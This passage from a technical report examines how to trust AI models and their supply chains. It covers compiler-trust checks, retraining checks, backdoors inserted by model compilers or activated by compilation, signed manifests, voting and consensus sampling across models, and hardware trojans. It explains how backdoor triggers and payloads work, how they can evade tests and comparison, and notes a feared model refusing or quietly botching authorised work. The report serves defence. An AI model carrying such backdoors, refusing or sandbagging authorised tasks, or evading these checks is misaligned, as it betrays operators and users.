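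The parallel with Thompson's compiler is closer when the company asks its agent to work on the monitor that restricts the agent. The model is then in the compiler's position, because it helps produce the program that is supposed to control it. But the model writes source code, so a reviewer might notice a weakness in it, whereas nobody could have found Thompson's backdoor by reading his source.

### Diverse double-compiling

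The programmer Henry Spencer suggested a defence against Thompson's attack in a few sentences in 1998, although according to Schneier everyone in computer security "knows" that there is none. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked the idea out, proved that it works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers.

In the simplest case, the supplier says that a compiler was compiled from its own source. Let A be the suspect executable, s the source it supposedly came from, and T a second compiler that somebody else made. The check has three steps:

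1. Compile s with T, which gives B = c(s, T).
2. Compile s again, this time with B, which gives C = c(s, B).
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will normally look nothing like A, because different compilers translate the same source differently. T may even produce code for another type of processor. But if A matches its source, A and B are translations of the same program, so they must behave alike. Wheeler illustrates this with a program that prints 2 + 2. Two compilers turn it into different executables, but both executables print 4. In the same way, A and B must output the same file when they compile s. B outputs C, and an A that matches its source reproduces itself, so C must be identical to A.

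Suppose that A contains Thompson's attack and T doesn't. B is a clean translation of a clean source, so C is clean too. A has extra code, so it doesn't match C.

Some compilers are built with an older version of themselves or a different compiler, called the parent. The first step then compiles the parent's source, s_P, and the second compiles the suspect compiler's source, s_A, so C = c(s_A, c(s_P, T)).

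Wheeler's proof relies on several assumptions. The checker must have the source of both the compiler and its parent. The build must be repeatable, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, so a compiler that writes the current time into its output would fail. Compiler T must be able to compile the source correctly, and T, the computer it runs on and the program that compares the files must not contain a backdoor that affects this test. T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways. The defender chooses T, possibly years after the attack, so an attacker would have to subvert compilers without knowing which ones matter.

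If the files match, A does what its source, s, specifies. Reading s is then worthwhile again, and still necessary, because s itself may contain a backdoor. An attacker can also add malicious code to the source of version 2 and delete it from version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the attack remains in version 3's executable, and a reviewer who read only the source of versions 1 and 3 would miss it. Wheeler therefore recommends repeating the check for every release.

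A mismatch shows only that one of the assumptions is false, and in Wheeler's trials the cause was often innocent. The first trial checked the Tiny C Compiler, with the much larger GCC as T. The files differed at first because the Tiny C Compiler had a bug in how it handled certain numbers, and it stored 10-byte numbers in 12-byte slots without setting the two spare bytes. After Wheeler fixed both problems, the files matched.

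Wheeler then tested two small Lisp compilers, one clean and one built to attack a login program. Each could reproduce its own executable from the clean compiler's source, so both passed an ordinary rebuild test. Double-compiling that source produced an executable that matched the clean compiler but not the malicious one, and the part that differed contained a reference to the login program.

The largest trial used GCC, with Intel's compiler as T. It failed at first because GCC stores the name of the folder it was built in, and because the build process copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it, as the documentation said it would. Once Wheeler had dealt with both problems, the two versions of GCC were identical. He had hoped to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it built that copy.

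Others have used the method since. Skrimstad (2018), in *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, built a self-copying attack on the compiler for the Go language and detected it by double-compiling with three starting compilers, which made it possible to identify the one that had introduced the attack. Wheeler also describes a check of GNU Mes, a small compiler from which people can rebuild an entire operating system. The Mes developers got identical results on three versions of Linux, but the compilers they used were mostly different releases of GCC, so a backdoor common to all of those releases could have gone unnoticed.

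Thompson's moral was too pessimistic about compilers, because users can check code they didn't write if they have readable source, a repeatable build and an independent second compiler.

### Repeating a training run

A similar check on weights would treat the training data as the source code and the training run as the compilation. Let D be the data in the order in which the developer used it, r the recipe (the training code, its settings and every random seed) and W the published weights. A second party would compute W′ = train(D, r) and compare W′ with W. That party would need:

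- all of the data, including the fine-tuning examples and everything the model encountered during reinforcement learning
- the complete recipe, down to the version of each software library
- arithmetic that gives exactly the same result every time
- enough chips to repeat the run
- chips and software that don't share a backdoor with the developer's

Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights without the data, so the check usually fails at the first item. The arithmetic is the hardest technical problem. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes out as 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 comes out as 1. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the chip and the software, and sometimes from one run to the next. Each training step starts from the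 weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow.

Wheeler's method works even when T translates differently, because B's output depends only on what s means, so the second compilation removes the difference. Training has no equivalent step. A recipe that fixed the order and rounding of every operation would produce the same weights on any chip that followed it, but training would probably be slower, since much of the speed comes from rearranging operations.

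The checker could instead accept weights that differ by less than some threshold, but an attacker could then try to make a backdoor small enough to stay below it.

Rerunning only part of the training would save money but could easily miss an attack. Suppose the developer saved the weights at regular intervals, dividing the run into 1,000 stretches, and a checker reruns 50 of them at random. If an attacker interfered in only one stretch, the checker has a 5% chance of catching it.

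An exact match on the whole run would still rule out a hand-edited checkpoint, an undisclosed fine-tune and a file swapped by an insider. It would not rule out poisoned data, because an honest rerun reproduces the backdoor too. The next step for a compiler is to read the source, but the equivalent for a model would be to search all the training text for something like Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents.

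### Backdoors that depend on the model compiler

Even if the weights are clean, other software has to process them before the model can run. One example is a model compiler, which translates a network into machine code for a particular type of chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker who controls this compiler can insert a backdoor without changing the weights.

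Their altered compiler adds a small trigger detector alongside the network. Let f(x) be the network's output for input x and m the output that the attacker wants. Let q be 1 if the detector finds the trigger in x and 0 if it doesn't. The compiled program then outputs

y = (1 − q) · f(x) + q · m.

For a clean input, q is 0 and y is exactly f(x), so the backdoor doesn't lower accuracy. In tests on image and text classifiers, the backdoor worked every time the trigger was present. Clifford and colleagues didn't test agents, but the formula doesn't require the output to be a label.

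Checks on the training data or the weights can't find this backdoor, because it is in neither. Trying out inputs is hopeless for images, because the trigger was one of 2^300 possible patterns. The text trigger was one of only about five million, so a tester who knew the scheme could try them all, although the trigger didn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The backdoor was present in the compiled program, where it added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. Clifford and colleagues thought an inspector would be unlikely to find those lines without knowing what to look for.

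One possible defence is to run the model twice, once with a little random noise added to the input, and check whether the two outputs disagree completely. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. Clifford and colleagues concluded that people who use models for safety-critical work should reject precompiled models, along with proprietary compilers that they can't verify.

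*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers the opposite case, in which the compiler has not been tampered with and the weights carry a backdoor that works only after the model is compiled. Developers often test a model uncompiled because that is simpler, then compile it for deployment so that it runs faster.

Their attacks exploit the rounding differences described above, since compiling a model changes how it groups its calculations. A language model scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and in the simplest case outputs the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues trained the model so that, for a chosen input, the correct token scored only just higher than the attacker's token. Compiling the model shifts the gap between the two scores slightly. If the shift puts the attacker's token ahead, the compiled model outputs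 that token while the uncompiled model still outputs the correct one.

This attack works only on inputs that the attacker chose in advance. A second attack combines compilation with a trigger and works on any input. Wang and colleagues tested it on four language models with 1 to 3 billion weights and on four tasks, including choosing tool calls. When the models were compiled with the Inductor compiler, the trigger produced the attacker's output in about 90% of cases on average, ranging from 70% to 100% across combinations of model and task. Uncompiled, the models answered correctly in about 93% of cases even with the trigger present. Without the trigger, accuracy was perfect whether or not the models were compiled.

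The second attack may be hard to use against the software company. Its trigger is a set of numbers added to the model's internal representation of the text, and an attacker who can only plant words in a repository may be unable to supply them. The backdoor is also fragile. Wang and colleagues report that a little fine-tuning on clean examples is an effective defence, whereas the more ordinary backdoors that Zhan and colleagues tested often survived much more training.

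A company that tests the uncompiled model and deploys the compiled one is testing the wrong program. Syros and colleagues' backdoor caused the same problem when a model was tested in one harness and deployed in another. The company should test the compiled program it will deploy, on the same type of chip and in the same harness. Wang and colleagues also suggest comparing the optimised model's outputs with those of the version that passed the tests.

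### What a signature establishes

A developer can at least let buyers confirm that they have the files it released. It does this with a signed manifest, which works as follows:

1. The developer computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.
2. The developer lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key.
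3. The buyer checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

If every check passes, someone with the private key signed the manifest, and the files haven't changed since. The manifest has to cover every file that affects the model's behaviour. If it left out the chat template, for instance, an attacker could use the kind of backdoor Fogel and colleagues described without changing a signed file.

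The signature doesn't show that the model is safe. Clifford and colleagues point out that a buyer who relies on the signature must also trust the signer's whole supply chain. Wheeler cites a similar warning from the developers of Qubes, a security-focused operating system, that a person who signs software may be malicious, acting under threat, or using a compromised laptop.

A lineage record states which base model the developer started from, what data they used and what training they did. If the developer signs the record, buyers know who made these claims and the developer can't easily change them later, but the claims may still be false. A buyer can test some of the claims, for example by comparing a checkpoint with its declared base, but only a full retraining check would test them all.

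The table applies these definitions to five kinds of attack. It assumes an exact retraining check, which no large developer currently offers to outsiders.

| Attack | Does the signature check catch it? | Does exact retraining catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned text on the public web | No | No, the rerun learns the same backdoor |
| Malicious fine-tune by the publisher | No, the publisher signs it | Yes, if the declared data leave out the poisoned examples |
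| Weights altered after signing | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoor added by the buyer's model compiler | No | No, the weights are clean |
| Weights that misbehave only when compiled | No, the publisher signs them | Yes, if the declared recipe leaves out the tampering |

Signing the weights file takes little effort and stops outsiders from replacing it on its way to the buyer, so the company should insist on it. But signing does not protect against the supplier, or against anyone who deceived the supplier before the file was signed.

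### Excluding a supplier

A buyer that can't verify the weights can still decide which suppliers to use. The US Department of Defense did this in February 2026, when it designated Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply chain risk.

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the dispute began in contract talks. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, the Pentagon excluded the company under two separate legal designations, which Anthropic challenged in two courts.

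On 25 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld one of the designations by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that the model wouldn't carry out national-security work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

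The court accepted a fear about what the supplier might do to the model, which didn't depend on anyone finding a backdoor in Claude. Runtime controls handle the feared harm badly, because a reference monitor can block a forbidden action but can't stop a model from refusing a task or deliberately doing it badly. The case for starting with the weights and their supplier is therefore much stronger for a buyer with this worry than for the software company, which mainly fears harmful actions.

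Exclusion is a crude remedy, because the department still needs a model and can't read a replacement's weights any better than Claude's. If a supplier agreed to hand over a copy of the weights, the buyer could record their hashes and run that copy on its own machines. The supplier could then no longer change the model without the buyer's knowledge. This wouldn't protect against behaviour already in the weights on delivery.

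A designation can also result from something other than evidence about a model. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled the department's other designation unlawful because, as Huamani reports, it punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on how to use AI. The two courts considered different legal rules, so the September ruling left the California decision in place. Another buyer deciding whether to run Claude would learn from the designation that the department distrusted Anthropic, but would learn very little about whether the weights contain a backdoor.

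## The case for comparing several independent models

A company that can't verify any one supplier's weights can still get models from several suppliers and compare what they do. Diverse double-compiling applies this idea to compilers. People who favour comparison think an operator can build a trustworthy system even if only some of its parts are trustworthy and the operator doesn't know which. The software company might give each task to three models from different developers and act only when at least two agree.

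Comparing several independent models could help catch a permitted edit that contains a security hole, which reference monitors and signatures both handle badly. A clean model given the same request would be unlikely to introduce the same hole, so a comparison might expose it.

### Voting

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The computer runs all N versions on every input, and a voting program outputs the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least two fail is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 0.001, that is about three in a million.

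Two versions are enough when the system can stop safely. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Similarly, an agent could stop and ask a person when its two models disagree. A single compromised model could hold up the work, but it couldn't get a harmful action through on its own.

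Agreement is harder to reach when components must exchange messages and some send false ones. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) described this as the Byzantine generals problem, in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some are traitors. Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, A and B. A hears "attack" from the commander, but B reports hearing "retreat". Either B is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and A can't tell which. So three generals can't reliably agree if one is a traitor. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, or four members for one traitor and seven for two.

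The company needs fewer models if they never message each other. When the harness collects the answers and counts the votes, no model can send conflicting answers to different recipients. Then 2f + 1 models are enough to tolerate f compromised ones, so three can tolerate one, provided that the clean models give the same answer. The vote-counting code becomes part of the trusted computing base. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also uses 2f + 1 models, but for a different reason: it assumes that model errors aren't adversarial, which is false for a backdoor.

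Letting the models negotiate seems to work badly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of agents built on two small Qwen models tried to settle on a number. One adversarial agent was enough to make agreement collapse, and larger groups did worse even when every agent was honest. A likely reason, given in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, is that classical agreement protocols assume deterministic and verifiable behaviour, and the behaviour of language-model agents is neither.

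### Programmers who make the same mistakes

The figure of three in a million depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by having 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

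Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, there would have been fewer than 130 such cases on average, given how often each program failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, above the threshold of 2.33.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students checking whether three points lie on a straight line tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. Shared faults also appeared across the two universities, so separating the teams hadn't prevented them.

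Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen when nobody copies anybody. Some inputs are simply hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If we pick two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

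P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain, which happens only when every input is equally hard. Suppose every programmer handles 99% of inputs correctly, but 10% of programmers fail on each of the remaining 1%. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on one in 10,000.

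In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, five versions would reach a failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but 17 are needed when some inputs are harder than others. Adding versions can even do harm, because on any input where most programmers would make the same mistake, a larger group is more likely to contain a wrong majority.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later with AI agents as the programmers. It tried 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 predicted. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification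 called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one bad program, which any two good ones could outvote. Almost a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, about 416 on average, because their members shared a mistake.

### How often language models err together

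Language models learn from much the same text, so one would expect them to share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at cases where two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one set of questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same developer or base architecture shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers, which makes it harder for a company to find three models that are both accurate and independent.

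A standard formula turns correlation into an effective number of votes. If N models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 models worth 1.65. For forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, those three models are worth 1.2.

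Results for code look somewhat better. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Mixing models helped much more than mixing programming languages or prompts.

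Even these correlations can understate how often all the models fail together, because they describe only pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so no vote among them could get those problems right. That is 5.2% of the problems, compared with about 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but the shared failures were clearly more common than predicted.

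Voting can also reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

### Whether backdoors coincide

These figures all measure unintentional errors, and a backdoor may behave differently. Models fail together on hard questions because the questions are hard, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary file path that a clean model handles like any other. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ for a triggered input is the share of models that carry that backdoor. If the attacker compromised only one of the three models, the other two should outvote it.

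Comparing diverse models may protect better against sabotage than against error. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) makes a related point about jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safety training. One jailbreak often works on many models, so comparing models helps little. An attacker who relies on a backdoor, however, has to plant the same one in several models to defeat the comparison.

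But an attacker can sometimes do this in a single step. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public text and may start from the same base model or train on its outputs. For example, a backdoor in Kimi K2.5 could also be in Cursor's Composer 2, which was built on that model. Poisoned web pages could reach every developer that collects them. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together because they share a fault or a source.

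Suppose each of the company's three models has a 5% chance of carrying a backdoor. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least two models are compromised is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

Now suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points come from a shared source that compromises all three models at once. Otherwise, each model is compromised separately with probability q, where 0.02 + 0.98q = 0.05, so q is about 3.1%. The probability of a compromised majority becomes

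0.02 + 0.98 × (3q²(1 − q) + q³) ≈ 2.3%.

The same calculation for other ways of deciding gives the following chances that compromised models can push an action through.

| Who must agree | Independent | 2 points from a shared source |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three models | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Three of five models | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| All three models | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Adding models or using a stricter rule greatly reduces the risk in the middle column but barely changes it in the last, where it can't fall below 2%. Requiring all three models to agree also lets a single compromised model block the work, and if each model's chance of being compromised is independent of the others', there is a 14% probability that at least one is compromised.

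The gap is probably larger than the table shows. Two unrelated attackers would choose different triggers and payloads, so their models would rarely misbehave on the same input, and even more rarely in the same way. The 0.7% therefore overstates the danger. When the backdoors have one source, the trigger and payload are likely to match, so almost all of the 2% is real danger.

Nobody knows the true percentages. Researchers can measure how often models make ordinary mistakes on the same questions by giving them many questions, but they can't measure how often backdoors activate together without knowing the triggers. Aerospace engineers faced a similar problem with rare failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that software versions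 fail independently.

The company can still make a shared source less likely. It can check which base each model started from and, as *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes for models that interpret images, give each family of models a single vote. It can also include an older model whose weights it saved before a recent attacker could have altered them. Poisoning every developer's models through the web may also be difficult, since Hu and colleagues' backdoor seldom worked when they used only a few thousand documents. A shared base model is the bigger worry, because the models built on it start with its weights.

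### Consensus sampling

An ordinary vote requires matching answers, but two models almost never write the same paragraph. Kalai and colleagues compare probabilities instead. A language model can compute how likely it would have been to produce any given text, including text that another model wrote. If only one of three models was at all likely to produce an output, the output is suspicious.

Their method, consensus sampling, takes k models, a number s of models that the user assumes to be safe, and a number of rounds R. It doesn't need to know which s models are safe. Each round goes like this:

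1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an output y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

If no round accepts an output, the method abstains, meaning that it returns nothing.

Let U be any set of harmful outputs. Kalai and colleagues prove that

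Pr[output in U] ≤ R × (average probability of U under the s safest models).

In any round, the probability of drawing y and accepting it is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to y. That average can't exceed the average over the s safe models, whatever the other models do. Adding up R rounds gives the factor R. Nobody has to define U in advance, so the result covers security holes that no reviewer would recognise.

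Suppose the company has three models, two clean and one backdoored, and sets R = 4. When the input contains the trigger, the backdoored model always outputs the payload, and each clean model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the same text. If the company picked a model at random, it would get the payload a third of the time. With consensus sampling, the probability is at most four in a billion.

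This guarantee rests on two assumptions. First, at least s models must be safe on that input, which may not hold if the models share sources. Second, the probabilities must be correct. Suppose a supplier hosts the backdoored model and falsely reports that the payload had a probability of one in a billion. The three models' reported probabilities are then similar, and the method accepts the payload whenever the payload is drawn. The company should therefore run the weights itself and compute the probabilities with its own code, which rules out many commercial models.

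How often the method abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. For two safe models with output probabilities p₁ and p₂, the overlap is

Δ = Σ min(p₁(y), p₂(y)),

summed over all outputs y. It is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they never produce the same output. With three models, two of them safe, the chance of abstaining is at most (1 − Δ/2)^R. For Δ = 0.2 this is 0.9^R, so getting it below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times that of the safe models. The bound on abstention needs a safe majority. The bound on harm doesn't, but without a safe majority an attacker may be able to make the method abstain every time.

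Long texts are the main obstacle. Suppose one clean model gives each token of a 500-token answer 99% of the probability that another clean model gives it. The ratio for the whole answer is then 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Kalai and colleagues say that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and they suggest steering several models towards the outputs of one small, simple model. Low overlap is much less of a problem for short, tightly specified answers, and for a yes-or-no question overlap just means that the models agree.

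One experiment tested consensus sampling on images, with one of three sources hiding a credit card number in each picture. Across 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number, and with R = 4 it never abstained. But the other two sources were the same model, so their output distributions overlapped completely. The experiment shows that the algorithm works as the proof predicts, but not whether real models overlap enough to use it.

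A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tracks acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and uses them to identify models that are unsafe to sample from on a given task.

The guarantee is also harder to apply to agents because it covers only one response at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that a response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret beyond what the safe models would reveal, or about 2.3 bits when R = 4. An agent that works for hours may produce hundreds of responses, and after about 110 of them the bound no longer rules out leaking a complete 256-bit key. Kalai and colleagues leave the extension to agents for future work.

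### Scoring generated code

McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes a simpler comparison for code. Several models each write a solution to the same request, then score each other's solutions. Each score is the average log probability per token that the scoring model assigns to the code, which is high if the code resembles what that model would have written. The system keeps the solution with the highest average score. If one compromised model inserts something strange, its solution should score badly.

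McDanel states two assumptions: the models must have different origins, and the malicious part must be large relative to the whole solution. The second is a serious weakness because the score is an average, so an attacker could make malicious code harder to detect by writing a longer solution. Suppose ten malicious tokens each have a log probability 9 lower than normal. They lower the average by 1.8 in a 50-token solution, which stands out, but by only 0.18 in a 500-token solution, which could easily be an ordinary difference in style.

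Consensus sampling avoids this dilution because it multiplies token probabilities instead of averaging them, so ten very unlikely tokens are enough to get an output of any length rejected. But multiplication also makes clean models assign diverging probabilities to long texts. As a result, consensus sampling catches small attacks that McDanel's score can miss, but it may return nothing for long code, which McDanel's score can handle.

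Both methods look for unlikely code, so they can miss security holes that are common. Programmers and models often omit the check on an input's length, and a backdoor designed to omit it would produce code that clean models rate as likely. McDanel reports no experiment, so nobody knows how often the score would catch a real attack.

### What to compare when the model is an agent

Agents are even harder to compare than pieces of code. If three models are asked to fix a failing test, one may run the test, another may open the test file, and a third may search the repository for a function. All three are sensible first steps, but a vote would produce no majority. After that, each model has seen different results, so their next calls are responses to different inputs. The harness could execute one model's call and show the result to all three, but it would still need a way to choose which call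 to execute.

Comparing effects makes more sense, because the order of the steps then doesn't matter. The company could let each model finish the task in its own sandbox, with its own copy of the repository, and then list which servers it contacted, which packages it installed and which files it changed. If one model uploaded a file to a server that the others never used, the company could discard that run and investigate. This should expose payloads like those that Syros and colleagues planted, as long as the trigger doesn't set off the same backdoor in the other models. Clean models also differ in harmless ways, such as which library they install, so somebody would have to deal with false alarms.

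To check the code itself, the company could run the three edited programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs, as in N-version programming, since programs written differently can still give identical results. This would find a hole that changes the program's ordinary behaviour, but would miss one that opens only for a secret password, like the trap door in Multics, because no test would include the password. To catch that kind, the company would have to keep all three versions running in production and stop when they disagree. Few companies outside aviation and rail would pay for this.

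The models can also vote on narrow questions, such as whether a task requires reading the credentials file. Here the other models act as guard models, and the company must choose how many approvals an action needs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models on four tasks to work out these thresholds. It found that a good threshold depends on how much harm wrong approvals and wrong rejections do, and on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. That correlation can differ between good and bad cases.

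Comparing models doesn't protect secrets and can make a leak more likely. If all three models can read the release key, any one of them can leak it, and outvoting that model afterwards doesn't undo the leak. The chance that at least one of the three is compromised is 14%, compared with 5% for a single model.

### Splitting a secret among chips

Chip designers can use several untrusted parts without giving any one of them a whole secret. Companies often store signing keys in dedicated chips, but a chip may contain a hardware trojan, a malicious change to its design or manufacture. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) presents Myst, a system that divides each key among chips from different makers. The key stays secret as long as at least one of the chips is uncompromised.

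With three chips, it works roughly like this:

1. Each chip picks a random number, x₁, x₂ or x₃, and never reveals it. The key is x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, but nobody ever computes this sum.
2. Each chip computes a public value Yᵢ = xᵢ · G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Recovering xᵢ from Yᵢ is infeasible in practice.
3. The chips exchange hashes of their public values before they exchange the values themselves, so a malicious chip can't choose its own value after seeing the others. The sum of the three values is the public key.
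4. To decrypt a message that contains a point C, each chip computes xᵢ · C. These results add up to x · C, which is all that decryption needs.

Two malicious chips that pool all their data still lack the third number, and their shares alone leave every possible key equally likely. If each chip is independently compromised with probability p, the key is safe with probability 1 − p³, which is about 99.99% for p = 5%.

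The prototype had 120 chips in 40 groups of three and carried out 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second. Using several chips instead of one made these operations less than 1% slower, although creating a key took noticeably longer.

Here too, a single cause can compromise several chips. Chips from different brands may come from the same factory, and every chip in Myst runs software that Mavroudis and colleagues assume to be honest. The design is also less reliable, because one malicious chip can make the key unusable by refusing to take part. The operator could instead let any two of the three chips use the key. Then one chip could fail without stopping the work, but two malicious chips could steal the key. Mavroudis and colleagues chose to protect the key, reasoning that a chip that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that quietly leaks.

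The software company could keep its release key in such a system. The chips would compute signatures from separate shares of the key, so no single chip maker could compromise it. The company couldn't protect its source code from the agent this way, because a coding model has to read the code it edits. Like the release service, the chips would also sign bad code if an authorised computer sent it, so the company would still need a maintainer's approval.

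## Inspecting chips and weights for tampering

Myst lets a company use chips it can't trust, as long as it has several from different makers. Most buyers rely on one kind of chip and want to know whether somebody has tampered with it. People who favour inspection ask the same question about weights. They think tampering usually leaves traces, and they argue that if a buyer looks for them and finds none, the model is safe enough to use with sensible limits on what it can do.

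Engineers have been trying to detect tampering in chips for longer than in model weights. The US Department of Defense publicly warned about hardware trojans in 2005, and researchers have since built many of their own to test which inspections detect them.

### Where hardware trojans get in

Few companies that design chips also manufacture them. A designer may buy circuit blocks from other firms, arrange everything with commercial software, and send the layout (a file that gives the position of every part) to a factory called a foundry, often in another country. Other firms then package and distribute the chips. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues pointed out in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that any of these firms could be the attacker, but added that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan outside a laboratory. Counterfeit chips were already a problem, though. In 2010,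 the US authorities charged a broker with selling them, many meant for train brakes, fighter-jet radar and missile control.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) describes attacks that need only one person with access to the chip's layout file, such as a foundry employee or somebody who intercepts the file on its way to the foundry.

Manufacturers test chips by feeding in inputs and checking the outputs. This works well for ordinary defects, but a trojan can stay inactive until it receives an input that no tester will try. Suppose it activates when one particular 64-bit number appears. Trying all 2^64 possibilities at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Engineers usually choose test inputs that exercise every part in the design, but this doesn't help because the trojan's parts aren't in the design. Many chips also test themselves when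 they start up, but an attacker can tamper with the self-test or build a trojan that doesn't affect what the test checks.

### Power fingerprints

A trojan that is waiting for its trigger may still use a little power. In 2007, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a way to detect this without taking every chip apart:

1. Pick a few chips from the batch and record their power use while they process a fixed set of inputs.
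2. Take those chips apart and check them against the layout. This destroys them, but if they turn out to be clean, the recordings become a fingerprint of a clean chip.
3. Record the remaining chips on the same inputs, and use a statistical test to flag any that don't match the fingerprint.

The chips from step 2 are known to be untampered, so they serve as a clean reference to compare suspect chips against. Chip engineers call such a reference a golden chip.

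The difficulty is that two clean chips never use exactly the same power. One can write the recording from chip i at time t as

pᵢ(t) = m(t) + vᵢ(t) + nᵢ(t) + τᵢ(t),

where m is the normal power use of the design, vᵢ comes from small accidents of manufacture, nᵢ is measurement noise, and τᵢ is the trojan's contribution, which is zero for a clean chip. Repeating the measurement and averaging shrinks nᵢ, but vᵢ stays the same every time. A trojan therefore escapes if τᵢ is small compared with the usual differences between clean chips.

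In Agrawal's simulations, the method detected trojans about 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. On a chip with 1.5 million cells (small standard blocks, such as a logic gate), that means a trojan of about 150 to 1,500 cells, but several trojans described below need only one or two cells.

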